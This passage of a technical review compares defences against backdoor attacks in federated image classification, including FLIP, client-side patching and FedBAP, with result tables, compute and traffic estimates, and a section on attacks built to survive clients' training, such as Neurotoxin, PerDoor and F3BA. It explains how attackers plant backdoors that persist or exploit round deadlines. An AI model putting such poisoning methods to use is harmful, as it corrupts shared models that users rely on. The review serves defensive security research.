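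| Krum | 0.14 / 97.59 | 20.03 / 73.18 | 18.79 / 40.29 |
| FLTrust | 20.60 / 91.96 | 35.36 / 74.63 | 68.70 / 74.85 |
| Median | 66.01 / 98.14 | 99.34 / 84.07 | 69.99 / 57.01 |
| RFA | 100.00 / 98.54 | 100.00 / 85.69 | 63.10 / 79.39 |
| FLIP | 1.93 / 96.62 | 17.65 / 72.99 | 22.90 / 71.28 |

FLIP is the only defence in the test that reduced attack success below 25% on all three datasets and kept a usable model on each. The other five rules left attack success at no less than 94% on MNIST, 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10. (For CIFAR-10, an appendix gives FLIP's attack success rate as 17.27% instead of 22.90%, without explaining the difference. It also gives 61.86% for Multi-Krum.)

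Zhang and colleagues conclude that all existing defences fail under continuous attack, but their figures for Krum do not support this. On MNIST, Krum had lower attack success and higher clean accuracy than FLIP. On Fashion-MNIST the two were almost level, with attack success 2.4 points higher under Krum and clean accuracy 0.2 points higher. Krum failed only on CIFAR-10, and only on accuracy. It keeps a single client's model in each round, which is enough for handwritten digits but not for colour photographs when each client has an uneven sample of the classes. Krum showed the same pattern in Yan and colleagues' 2025 tests.

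Krum came closest to FLIP, followed by FLTrust. To test FLTrust, Zhang and colleagues gave the server 100 clean examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. A real server may not have such examples.

Having four attackers in every round also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high share of attackers is one reason the aggregation rules failed. Rules that look for a minority of unusual updates can't easily identify the malicious ones when these make up 40% of the total and the honest updates differ widely from one another.

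Apart from Yan and colleagues, researchers have tested FLIP only occasionally since then. Lian and colleagues compared nineteen studies of coordinated backdoor attacks, and only one included a test against FLIP. That test used a network where clients exchange models directly, without a central server.

### What the confidence threshold contributes

FLIP's success rates under continuous attack depend on two mechanisms. The clients' training weakens the backdoor, and the confidence threshold then rejects many of the triggered images that still receive the target label. Zhang and colleagues also ran each mechanism without the other, with these attack success rates:

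| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 99.99% | 84.73% |
| Rejection only | 51.75% | 98.53% | 83.13% |
| Adversarial training only | 22.35% | 30.67% | 52.47% |
| Both | 1.93% | 17.65% | 22.90% |

On CIFAR-10, with adversarial training alone, the attack still succeeds more than half of the time. Rejecting low-confidence predictions alone achieves almost nothing, because the backdoored model assigns high confidence to the target label. After adversarial training, the same confidence threshold blocks more than half of the attacks that still succeed. The training evidently lowers the model's confidence on many triggered images without changing the predicted label, so the threshold rejects them.

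The threshold was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. The highest probability can fall below 0.3 only if at least four labels share the total, and below 0.4 only if at least three do. The rejected images are therefore ones on which the model is undecided among three or more labels. This may be because honest clients stamp similar patterns on images of many classes during training, which raises the scores of many labels at once.

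The MNIST result for rejection alone is odd because it implies that almost half of the triggered images received the target label with a probability below 0.3, in a model that the attacker could otherwise fool every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest training makes a model forget a backdoor quickly on such a simple dataset, but in their single-shot test, the backdoor in the undefended MNIST model still worked 80% of the time long after the attack had stopped. The figures with and without rejection may simply come from different training runs.

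A fair comparison with robust aggregation would treat every model the same way. Zhang and colleagues applied the threshold only to FLIP and consider it infeasible for most other defences, because those reject abnormal weights during training. But the threshold acts on the predictions of a finished model, so it can be used with any aggregation rule. The results for plain averaging suggest that it might not help much, but they did not test this in the paper.

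FLIP's lead is much smaller when neither it nor the other defences use rejection. Krum then has a lower attack success rate than FLIP on all three datasets, although its CIFAR-10 model is still too inaccurate to use. FLTrust's attack success rate on MNIST is slightly lower than FLIP's (20.60% against 22.35%), but its clean accuracy is also lower. On CIFAR-10, FLIP's advantage over RFA shrinks from 40 points to 11.

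A refusal is also not a correct answer. If a road sign has a trigger on it, the attacker no longer controls what a car's model reads, but the car still cannot read the sign. This counts as a successful defence when measured by attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many triggered images the defended model classified correctly.

The defender also has to choose the confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs from experiments in which they knew the trigger. On MNIST, confidence separated clean images from triggered ones with an area under the curve of 0.97, which means that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random triggered one 97% of the time. A real defender has no images with the attacker's trigger and would have to set the threshold using reconstructed triggers or a backdoor planted for the purpose. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 on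 MNIST lowered attack success only from 1.93% to 0.91% and rejected many clean images, so a strict threshold is not a safe default.

### FLIP after a single-shot attack

Zhang and colleagues did not use the threshold in their single-shot tests, so these results show the effect of training alone. Clients made ten passes over their data per round instead of five. FLIP reduced attack success from 80.12% to 0.13% on MNIST, from 96.72% to 3.16% on Fashion-MNIST and from 80.46% to 7.83% on CIFAR-10.

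Robust aggregation did about as well as FLIP. On MNIST, eight of the nine rules brought attack success below 0.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same eight reduced it to between 4.4% and 10.8%, slightly higher than with FLIP. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight had lower attack success than FLIP, with FLTrust lowest at 2.18%, and five of those seven also had higher clean accuracy. The ninth rule, a version of the trimmed mean, failed on all three datasets.

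This is unsurprising, because a single scaled update is easy to recognise and discard before it reaches the global model. If the server can inspect individual updates and only this kind of attack is expected, there is little reason to ask clients for adversarial training. The case for FLIP is stronger if secure aggregation hides the updates, or if the backdoor is already in the model when the defence begins.

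### Results of client-side patching

Molina-Coronado tested client-side patching on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a network of about 165,000 weights. Training lasted 50 rounds, and 40% of the clients were malicious. In each round the server chose between 60% and 90% of the clients at random, and each chosen client made three passes over its data. A small federation where most clients take part in every round is closer to a group of hospitals than to millions of phones.

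The three attacks were model replacement, the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues, and Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in weights that honest clients' updates hardly change. The table gives attack success rates and includes LFighter, the strongest of the five rival defences when data is spread evenly across clients. LFighter sorts the clients' updates into two clusters and treats the denser one as malicious.

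| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Patching | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | Model replacement | 98.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| | Distributed | 98.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| | Neurotoxin | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | Model replacement | 97.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| | Distributed | 97.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| | Neurotoxin | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, uneven | Model replacement | 99.1% | 6.4% | 99.1% |
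| | Distributed | 99.2% | 4.2% | 99.0% |
| | Neurotoxin | 83.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | Model replacement | 98.4% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| | Distributed | 98.8% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| | Neurotoxin | 56.4% | 0.4% | 68.5% |

On even data, LFighter was a better defence than patching. It stopped every attack completely, and its clean accuracy was at least as high. On uneven data, it barely reduced model replacement and the distributed attack, while patching kept the success rate of every attack to 6.4% or less. Each of the other four defences failed against at least one attack on both uneven datasets.

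The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates below 3%. That is true of the average, but three of the twelve results are higher, at 3.9%, 4.2% and 6.4%. Neurotoxin on evenly distributed data is also a poor test of any defence, because the attack hardly worked on the undefended model. The results for RoseAgg, a rival defence, under attack on evenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data are identical to those of the undefended model in every column, which looks like a copying error.

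These rates were measured without rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold, so the closest figure for FLIP on MNIST is 22.35%, not 1.93%. The two still measure different things, because FLIP's clients trained against malicious updates in every round and the server averaged the results, whereas malicious updates cannot counteract the repair if patched copies stay local. Neither paper tests the other's method, and other researchers do not appear to have tested client-side patching since. Client-side patching also has no published results on colour photographs, where FLIP did worst.

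### Clients with different mixes of classes

The patching results suggest that uneven data hurts filtering more than it hurts client training, but the comparison is flawed because the even federation had 100 clients and the uneven one had only 20. With 60,000 training images in each dataset, an average client held 600 images in the even federation and 3,000 in the uneven one. Honest clients therefore had, on average, five times as many images for their trigger search in the uneven federation, which was meant to be the harder setting.

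Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of classes more systematically on MNIST under a single-shot attack. A lower Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ means more uneven data.

| $\alpha$ | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75.97% | 0.34% |
| 0.4 | 80.36% | 0.41% |
| 0.6 | 80.06% | 0.60% |
| 0.8 | 81.90% | 1.39% |
| 1.0 | 81.19% | 1.86% |
| 2.0 | 93.25% | 1.96% |

Clean accuracy with FLIP stayed between 97.3% and 97.6%. Attack success under FLIP rose slightly as the data became more even. A stronger attack cannot fully explain this rise, because between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 1.0$ the undefended rate barely changed while the rate under FLIP rose from 0.41% to 1.86%. But all these differences are under two percentage points, and separate runs may vary by almost as much. The main single-shot result, at $\alpha = 0.5$, was 0.13%, lower than the figures on either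 side.

At $\alpha = 0.2$, an average client would have five or fewer images for nearly half of the ten classes. FLIP still worked, probably because the trigger was effective on every class. A trigger for a single class would be a harder test, as would a continuous attack, which Zhang and colleagues tested only at $\alpha = 0.5$. Most aggregation rules also succeed against a single-shot attack on MNIST.

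Several of those rules do perform worse on uneven data in harder settings. *FLAIN* (2024) tested them against the distributed attack at $\alpha = 0.5$. Krum worked only on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where it stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 12.9% on average. Median failed on several datasets. RLR nearly failed on CIFAR-10 because the honest clients' weight changes differed too much in direction.

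### Clients whose images look different

Clients' images can also look different even when they show the same classes. One client's digits may be scans of handwriting while another's are photographs of house numbers. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this *domain skew* and tests how it affects defences against backdoors.

The digit federation had 20 clients, divided equally among four sources of images. In each group, 40% of the clients were malicious. Every client took part in every round, and the attack ran for the last 100 of 200 rounds. With plain averaging, a fixed trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time. The rate was 98.6% with Multi-Krum and 95.9% with FLAME. LockDown, the best existing defence, reduced it to 32.1%, but clean accuracy was only 53.6%.

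Tan and colleagues explain that honest updates differ so much under domain skew that malicious ones no longer stand out. This problem does not directly affect FLIP or client-side patching, since neither has to tell honest updates from malicious ones. If a fixed patch fools the model on every kind of digit, a search on any one kind should also be able to find it. Both methods may therefore work better than filtering under domain skew, but Tan and colleagues tested neither, so this is a conjecture.

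Domain skew could still hurt client training in other ways. A trigger search on house numbers may find natural features that mean nothing on handwriting, and clients would then train on patterns that do not help one another. The repair may also work better in some domains than in others. In the digits test, a defence called MMA held attack success to 3.1% on MNIST images but left it at 53.9% on synthetic digits with the same global model, a difference that an average over all clients would hide.

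One of their experiments gives some reassurance that honest clients' training does not plant a backdoor of its own. Attackers stamped the trigger on their images but left the labels correct, as honest clients do with reconstructed triggers. Attack success was only 1.4% on digits and 3.8% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Tan and colleagues propose that the server stop averaging the classifier. Each client trains and keeps its own, and the server averages only a small module that adjusts the style of the images, such as their brightness and texture. Attack success fell to 0.7% on digits and 2.2% on PACS, and about 90% of the triggered digits received their correct label. However, the federation no longer produces a single shared model, which also happens with client-side patching if the patched copies stay local. A newcomer without its own labelled images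 could not train a classifier and would gain little from joining.

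## The cost in accuracy, computation and communication

FLIP lowers clean accuracy in two ways. Adversarial training makes the model misclassify some clean images it used to get right, and the confidence threshold then rejects others it would have classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured clean accuracy under continuous attack with and without the threshold, so their results show roughly how much each step lowers accuracy.

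| Dataset | No defence | Training only | Training and threshold | Points lost to training | Points lost to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.71% | 97.20% | 96.62% | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.35% | 78.76% | 72.99% | 1.59 | 5.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.83% | 75.31% | 71.28% | 2.52 | 4.03 |

The threshold accounts for about 60% of the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 80% on Fashion-MNIST, but little more than a quarter on MNIST. These figures count a refusal as an error, although it may do less harm than a wrong answer. A hospital could pass a refused scan to a radiologist, but a misclassified one might go unnoticed. The model probably refuses more often than the table suggests, because refusing an image it would have misclassified anyway doesn't change clean accuracy.

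On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points without adversarial training and by 5.8 points with it, so the training must have made the model less confident on clean images too. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' claim that confidence on clean images stays largely intact after the training. CIFAR-10 shows no such effect, since the threshold lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points without the training and 4.0 with it.

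### Raising the threshold

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues tried three thresholds under continuous attack:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.20% | 22.35% |
| 0.3 | 96.62% | 1.93% |
| 0.7 | 88.86% | 0.91% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points and attack success by 20 points. Raising it further to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by another 7.8 points and attack success by only one more. Three settings are too few to locate the best value, which could be above or below 0.3. They also come from the dataset on which rejection reduces accuracy least. Zhang and colleagues published no such comparison for CIFAR-10, where a threshold of 0.4 already reduces accuracy by four points.

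### Why training lowers accuracy

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy loss to a general trade-off with robustness, which Tsipras and colleagues described in 2019. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint features, even though these can be useful on ordinary images.

Adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on clean data. Suppose a model sorts inputs into two classes using one conspicuous feature, which points to the right class 90% of the time, and 100 faint features. Each faint feature has an average value of 0.3 in the direction of the right class and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean points to the right class 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every faint feature by 0.6 reverses the mean, and a model that relies on it is almost always wrong. Adversarial training pushes the model towards the conspicuous feature, which lowers its clean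 accuracy from 99.9% to 90%.

This trade-off probably explains only a small part of FLIP's loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on the attacker's real trigger lowered accuracy by half a point, while training on reconstructed triggers lowered it by 4.1 points, so imperfect triggers seem to cause most of the loss. The amount of training may also matter. The 4.1-point loss comes from the single-shot test, in which clients made ten passes over their data per round. With five passes, under continuous attack, the loss was 2.5 points.

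Yan and colleagues later tested FLIP in nine combinations of attack, network and dataset with uneven data, and found almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with an undefended model, clean accuracy changed by −0.1 points on average, with a range of −2.0 to +0.9. Their clients trained for two passes per round at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas Zhang and colleagues used five passes at 0.1. Yan and colleagues also describe FLIP without its confidence threshold. Either difference could explain why they found so little loss. The lighter training may also have weakened the defense, since FLIP was unstable in some of these tests and failed against the A3FL attack.

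Their own method, FedBAP, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on Fashion-MNIST by between 1.1 and 2.2 points, depending on the attack.

In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, patching lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 points on even data and 1.6 points on uneven data, compared with no defence. These averages cover the paper's three attacks and two datasets. The largest loss was 2.4 points.

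Without an attack, patching does not appear to reduce accuracy. Clean accuracy matched the undefended model's to three decimal places in three of four settings and was half a point higher in the fourth. This is suspicious, because clients cannot know whether an attack is under way and would have to patch in either case. Fine-tuning on stamped images should change at least a few predictions, so these runs may have left the patching out. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for FLIP in a federation without attackers, although most federations that adopted it would presumably face no attack most of the time.

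### Clients that drift apart

Uneven data adds another problem. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) trained two convolutional networks, NIN and VGG-9, with five clients on even and uneven data. They used ten-step projected gradient descent to protect against adversarial examples, not backdoors.

| Network and dataset | Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy on perturbed images, adversarial training |
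|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | Even | 87% | 74.5% | 42% |
| | Uneven | 78.5% | 67% | 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Even | 90% | 75% | 44% |
| | Uneven | 86% | 68.5% | 36% |
| Small network, EMNIST | Even | 86.5% | 84% | 72% |
| | Uneven | 82.5% | 84% | 58% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 to 17.5 points, several times as much as FLIP did. Uneven data lowered accuracy on perturbed images by 6 to 14 points, but it did not consistently increase the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. That loss grew for VGG-9 and shrank slightly for NIN, and on uneven EMNIST data the adversarially trained model had the higher clean accuracy.

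Shah and colleagues attribute the weaker robustness to drift. All clients start a round with the same weights, but each then uses its own images to compute perturbations against its own changing model. The longer a client trains locally, the more its perturbations differ from those of other clients. After 50 local passes, two clients' internal representations were generally less similar with adversarial training than with ordinary training, especially in layers near the output. FLIP's clients may drift less, since they all search the same global model for triggers, but they still have different images and mistake different natural features for triggers.

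Better methods can recover some of the lost accuracy. Xiong and colleagues report that on uneven data, their version of federated adversarial training raised one network's clean accuracy by 3.0 points over the ordinary version, and its accuracy on perturbed images by 8.4 to 9.3 points. Clients can also add a small shared dataset to their own training data. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) found that this improved both kinds of accuracy even when each client held only one or two classes. However, someone has to supply images that every client is allowed to see.

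Language models lost less accuracy in a recent test. In *SafeLM* (2026), federated adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.1% on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks, and from 62.1% to 61.8% on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on adversarial inputs rose by 10.5 points on AdvGLUE and 11.1 points on ANLI. SafeLM's own method brought clean accuracy on AdvGLUE back to 86.9%.

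*RobQFL* (2025) found that models without any adversarial training consistently did best on very uneven MNIST and Fashion-MNIST data. It attributes this to clients' updates conflicting and cancelling one another. But these were quantum models, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

### Losses that an average hides

Zhang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Molina-Coronado all report clean accuracy as a single average, which can hide a large loss in a few classes.

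FLIP's threshold of 0.3 affects only images for which the model spreads its confidence across at least four labels. On Fashion-MNIST, shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats are an obvious group of four. If the whole loss of 5.8 points fell on these classes, each would lose about 14 points. A client with 70% of its images in the group would lose ten points, while one with only sandals and bags would lose none. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check because every test image is labelled.

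### Counting the computation

None of the three papers gives a running time, energy use or volume of traffic for its defence. Zhang and colleagues state only how the computation in FLIP's warm-up grows with the number of classes. Molina-Coronado calls client-side patching "lightweight and efficient" but reports no measurements of its efficiency. The computation and communication that each defence needs therefore have to be estimated by counting its steps.

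An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. If a client first perturbs each image with $k$ gradient steps, it needs $k$ more pairs of passes, so

$$\text{cost relative to ordinary training} \approx k+1$$

The five steps that Weng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 make training take about six times as much computation, and the ten steps that Shah and colleagues used make it take eleven times as much. The true factor can be lower, because the client does not need gradients for the weights while it perturbs the image. If the forward pass, the gradients for the layers' inputs and the gradients for the weights each take the same amount of computation, the factor for $k$ steps is $(2k+3)/3$, or 7.7 for ten steps.

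A client can also use single-step adversarial training. *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for brain-computer interfaces, does this to limit the load on devices with little computing power. By a simple count, a single step roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Trigger inversion has a different cost structure, because one search yields a pattern that the client can stamp on many images. Suppose a client normally takes $T$ training steps in a round. In FLIP it adds 64 stamped images to each batch of 64, which doubles the cost of every step. If it also searches $P$ pairs of labels with $S$ gradient steps each, the factor becomes

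$$2 + \frac{PS}{T}$$

An average CIFAR-10 client has 500 images, or about eight batches, so five passes take 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues give the length of the search only in their code. Assuming 100 steps per search, a client that searches ten pairs does 27 times the computation of ordinary local training, almost all of it in the search. The warm-up adds another 1,000 steps, once per client. FLIP's table of class distances is important because searching all 90 pairs in every round would take 9,000 steps and raise the factor to 227.

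FedBAP's published settings allow a fuller count of the added computation. On CIFAR-10, each client makes 1,000 passes to find the mask and another 100 to fill it with a pattern. Ordinary training would take an average client only 40 passes over the whole 200-round experiment, or 4,000 across all clients. FedBAP adds 110,000 for the initial search and about 10,000 for training on stamped images in the last 100 rounds, which brings the total to 31 times that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, where each client searches for 100 labels, the total is about 256 times that of ordinary training.

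Client-side patching fine-tunes the model late, which Molina-Coronado presents as a way to reduce overhead during training. But the trigger search in every round probably takes the most computation, and the patch uses only the patterns a client holds at the end. A client could instead search only the final model, but would lose the benefit of improving its patterns gradually.

### Slow devices and dropouts

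Operation counts can badly underestimate running time on a small device. In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) measured three federated methods that make models robust to noise, blur and bad weather. They trained a ResNet-18 network on small colour images using a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. The table gives each method's cost as a multiple of ordinary federated averaging's.

| Method | Operations | Memory | Time | Energy |
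|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAFA | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| FedAugMix | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| FedPrime | 3.00 | 2.57 | 21.46 | 5.73 |

FedAugMix and FedPrime need the same number of operations, but FedPrime took eight times as long. Neither method defends against backdoors, so these figures are only a guide to the kind of overhead to expect. Bekdache and Shanbhag also point out that training for fewer passes saves time but not memory, so a device without enough memory still can't take part.

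Some systems avoid this by moving data between memory and slower storage, which causes long delays. *FedProphet* (2024) trains the network in stages so that less of it has to be in memory at once. It kept the accuracy and robustness of ordinary federated adversarial training with 80% less memory and trained up to 10.8 times faster. Nobody appears to have combined it with trigger inversion.

Devices also differ greatly in speed. In *FedADAS* (2026), which trains models to recognise yawning drivers, one network's local training took 1.7 seconds per round on an A100 data-centre card and 14.3 seconds on a Nano board. If a defence made training require six times as much computation, as FedBAP's extra passes do, these times would grow to about 10 and 86 seconds. The server would have to wait for the slowest client or set a deadline and continue without that client's update.

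A deadline would favour the attacker. Malicious clients can skip the search for triggers and return their updates on time, so the clients that miss the deadline would be mostly honest. If a round has six honest clients and four malicious ones, and three of the honest clients miss the deadline, the malicious clients' share of the updates rises from 40% to 57%. In the earlier illustration with equal pushes, the probability of the target label settles at that share, so the attack would succeed on a typical image. Owners of slow devices would also have less influence on the model, and its accuracy on their data could fall.

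Bekdache and Shanbhag propose that clients train normally while the server makes the model robust, using unlabeled public images. This removes the burden of robust training from clients, but the method was designed for image corruption, and a server without the clients' data may not find the backdoor.

### Traffic per round and the number of rounds

Total traffic depends on how much the clients and the server send in each round and on the number of rounds. Reducing one does not always reduce the other. In *Heterogeneous Data-Aware Federated Learning* (2020), the setting with the least traffic reached the target accuracy with half the traffic of federated averaging. With 50 clients per round, training took only 83 rounds, but the reduction in traffic was smaller.

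FLIP does not change the traffic per round, because its clients return ordinary weights and do not send their triggers or tables. Client-side patching also adds no traffic if the patched copies stay on the devices. FedBAP adds a mask from each client and one loss value per participant in each later round, which is a few kilobytes. However, all 100 clients need the current global model for the initial search, not just the ten selected for that round. With a ResNet-18, the 90 extra downloads come to about 4 GB, roughly the traffic of four or five ordinary rounds.

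Correcting for drift can add communication or computation. According to *FedAdaVR* (2026), the popular correction SCAFFOLD sends a second set of values with the weights in both directions, which doubles the traffic. FedProx, another correction, adds only computation on the client.

### A budget for ResNet-18

A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters. At 4 bytes each, one copy takes 44.8 MB. In every round, ten clients each download one copy and upload another, so the total for $R$ rounds is

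$$2 \times 10 \times 44.8\ \text{MB} \times R = 0.896\,R\ \text{GB}$$

The table compares the 60 rounds from Zhang and colleagues' tests with two less favourable cases for a federation of 100 clients.

| Rounds | Assumption | Total traffic | Average per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The minimum in Zhang and colleagues' tests | 53.8 GB | 0.54 GB |
| 90 | 50% more rounds | 80.6 GB | 0.81 GB |
| 160 | The increase that Shah and colleagues observed | 143.4 GB | 1.43 GB |

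A client needs 45 seconds to return its model at 1 MB/s, the upload speed that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones. If training would otherwise have ended, all the traffic from the 60 rounds is extra. A federation that trains continuously, as a keyboard provider's might, would run those rounds anyway, so FLIP would add no traffic.

Compression can reduce these amounts. SafeLM used 4.05 GB where uncompressed federated averaging used 129.15 GB, a ratio of 32, as expected from sending one bit per parameter instead of 32. At that ratio, the 60 rounds would need 1.7 GB. In SafeLM's tests on AdvGLUE, adversarial training with one-bit updates lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs compared with full-precision updates. One-bit updates might also change how well clients can weaken a backdoor, which would need a separate test.

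### How many more rounds adversarial training needs

The last case in the table comes from a 2021 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who split CIFAR-10 unevenly among five clients. When each client made one pass over its data per round, ordinary federated averaging converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training took about 800. With 5 or 20 passes per round, accuracy on perturbed images rose much faster, but later in training it fell significantly, which they attribute to drift.

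FedDynAT starts with many local passes and reduces the number during training. It also penalises clients for changing weights that matter to other clients. It converged in 100 rounds, with 66.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.9% on perturbed ones. In the same setting, the plain method reached 67.5% and 36% after 800 rounds. The penalty requires each client to upload a second value for every weight, so the saving in traffic is smaller than the saving in rounds. Even if each FedDynAT round needed three times the traffic, 100 rounds would use less than half as much as 800 rounds of the plain method.

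In more recent results, SafeLM converged in 289 rounds and federated averaging in 287. This suggests that adversarial training need not slow a federation down, but SafeLM differs from federated averaging in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to a federation under attack. *Lorica* (2025) notes that most methods for federated adversarial training assume honest clients. FLIP also starts from a model that has already converged, so it does not have to repeat the several hundred rounds that Shah and colleagues counted. It only needs to run until attack success stops falling. Zhang and colleagues report attack success at only one point in training, so 60 rounds could be more than the defence needs or too few.

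## Attacks designed to survive the clients' training

Attackers can design a backdoor to outlast honest clients' ordinary training on clean images, or to withstand training against the trigger itself. Surviving one kind of training does not imply surviving the other. In the earlier linear example, a backdoor whose trigger sits on blank pixels survives any amount of clean training, but clients remove it in about 30 steps once they stamp the trigger on their images. Most attack papers measure only how long a backdoor lasts under ordinary training.

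### An attack that copies FLIP's search

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack on their own defence, FLIP. The malicious clients run the same trigger search as the honest ones, stamp the resulting patterns on their own images and train the backdoor on these images. The table compares this adaptive attack with the ordinary continuous attack, both against FLIP.

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adaptive | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adaptive |
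|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.93% | 0.61% | 96.62% | 96.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.65% | 18.94% | 72.99% | 73.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.90% | 14.02% | 71.28% | 60.08% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, and on Fashion-MNIST its success rate was only 1.3 points higher. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always use the ordinary attack. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

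The design probably explains the poor result. Malicious clients that stamp the patterns found by FLIP's search strengthen the backdoor where honest clients are trying to weaken it. Looking for a trigger that the search misses would make more sense. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether they measured attack success with the original trigger or the reconstructed ones.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to judge. Clean accuracy was 11 points lower than under the ordinary attack and almost 18 points lower than without a defence. Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a high attack success rate with no noticeable loss of accuracy. This attack achieved neither, so by that definition they are right to conclude that it is not effective.

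The attack failed as a backdoor but seriously damaged the model, which misclassified or rejected 40% of ordinary images. That would satisfy an attacker who wants to sabotage the federation. It could also help one who wants a backdoor, because if the operator blamed the defence for the lost accuracy and switched it off, the ordinary attack would again succeed about 85% of the time. A low attack success rate alone would hide this damage.

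The damage may arise because honest and malicious clients both stamp images with patterns that resemble natural features. If honest clients label an image of a deer stamped with a horse-like pattern as "deer" and malicious clients label it "bird", the model trains on contradictory labels for that feature. Zhang and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack without FLIP, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the attack alone.

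### Weights that honest updates rarely change

Neurotoxin (2022) puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients' updates hardly change, so that later rounds overwrite less of it. The blank-pixel trigger in the linear example lasts for the same reason, but that depends on the data having blank pixels. Neurotoxin searches the whole network for suitable weights.

Later comparisons suggest the advantage is modest. Lian and colleagues found that their version of Neurotoxin did no better than a plain single attacker, though they caution that it may be weaker than the tuned original. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, counts a defence as failed if the attack succeeds at least half the time. Neurotoxin did so in 21% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split.

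Client-side patching held Neurotoxin to 0.4% or less, but there appear to be no published tests of Neurotoxin against FLIP or FedBAP. The linear argument gives some reason to expect both defenses to work. Neurotoxin puts its backdoor in weights that honest updates rarely change, but which weights those are depends on what honest clients train on. Once clients stamp good imitations of the trigger on their images, the weights that carry the backdoor receive large gradients and no longer protect it. The attacker would need weights that training on the stamped images also rarely changes, and these would exist only if the reconstructed triggers missed part of the backdoor.

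Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2022), in *PerDoor*, choose weights that vary little between rounds and contribute little to clean accuracy. Their trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation, computed separately for each image. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data and 100 clients, one of them malicious. On average, the backdoor lasted 10.5 times as long as a conventional one planted in the same round. They also report high persistence under Krum and under FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another.

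Trigger inversion is poorly suited to PerDoor, because there is no common patch to find. Training on general perturbations would be the natural defence, but it would have to cover large changes. PerDoor's main setting allows a change of 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that training against changes this large would greatly lower clean accuracy. PerDoor's evaluation does not include adversarial training by clients.

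Adversarial perturbations can fool a model that has no backdoor, so some of PerDoor's measured success may come from this ordinary weakness rather than from the backdoor. Alam and colleagues reply that the effect of perturbations alone does not last, because the model's boundaries between classes keep changing.

F3BA, the attack proposed in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, combines changes to selected unimportant weights with a trigger optimised to suit the model. The paper separates the contribution of each part under CRFL, a defence that clips the model's weights and adds random noise. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

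| Attack | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training on poisoned images | 86.95% | 84.45% |
| Also changing selected weights | 88.90% | 85.58% |
| Also optimising the trigger | 99.01% | 98.79% |

Changing the weights added one or two points, and optimising the trigger added another 10 to 13. At least in this test, the trigger mattered more than which weights the attacker changed. The paper also reports that defences which refine the global model after averaging completely failed to erase the backdoor. Those defences run on the server, so the result does not settle how well F3BA would work against clients that train on reconstructed triggers.

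### Triggers that adapt to the model

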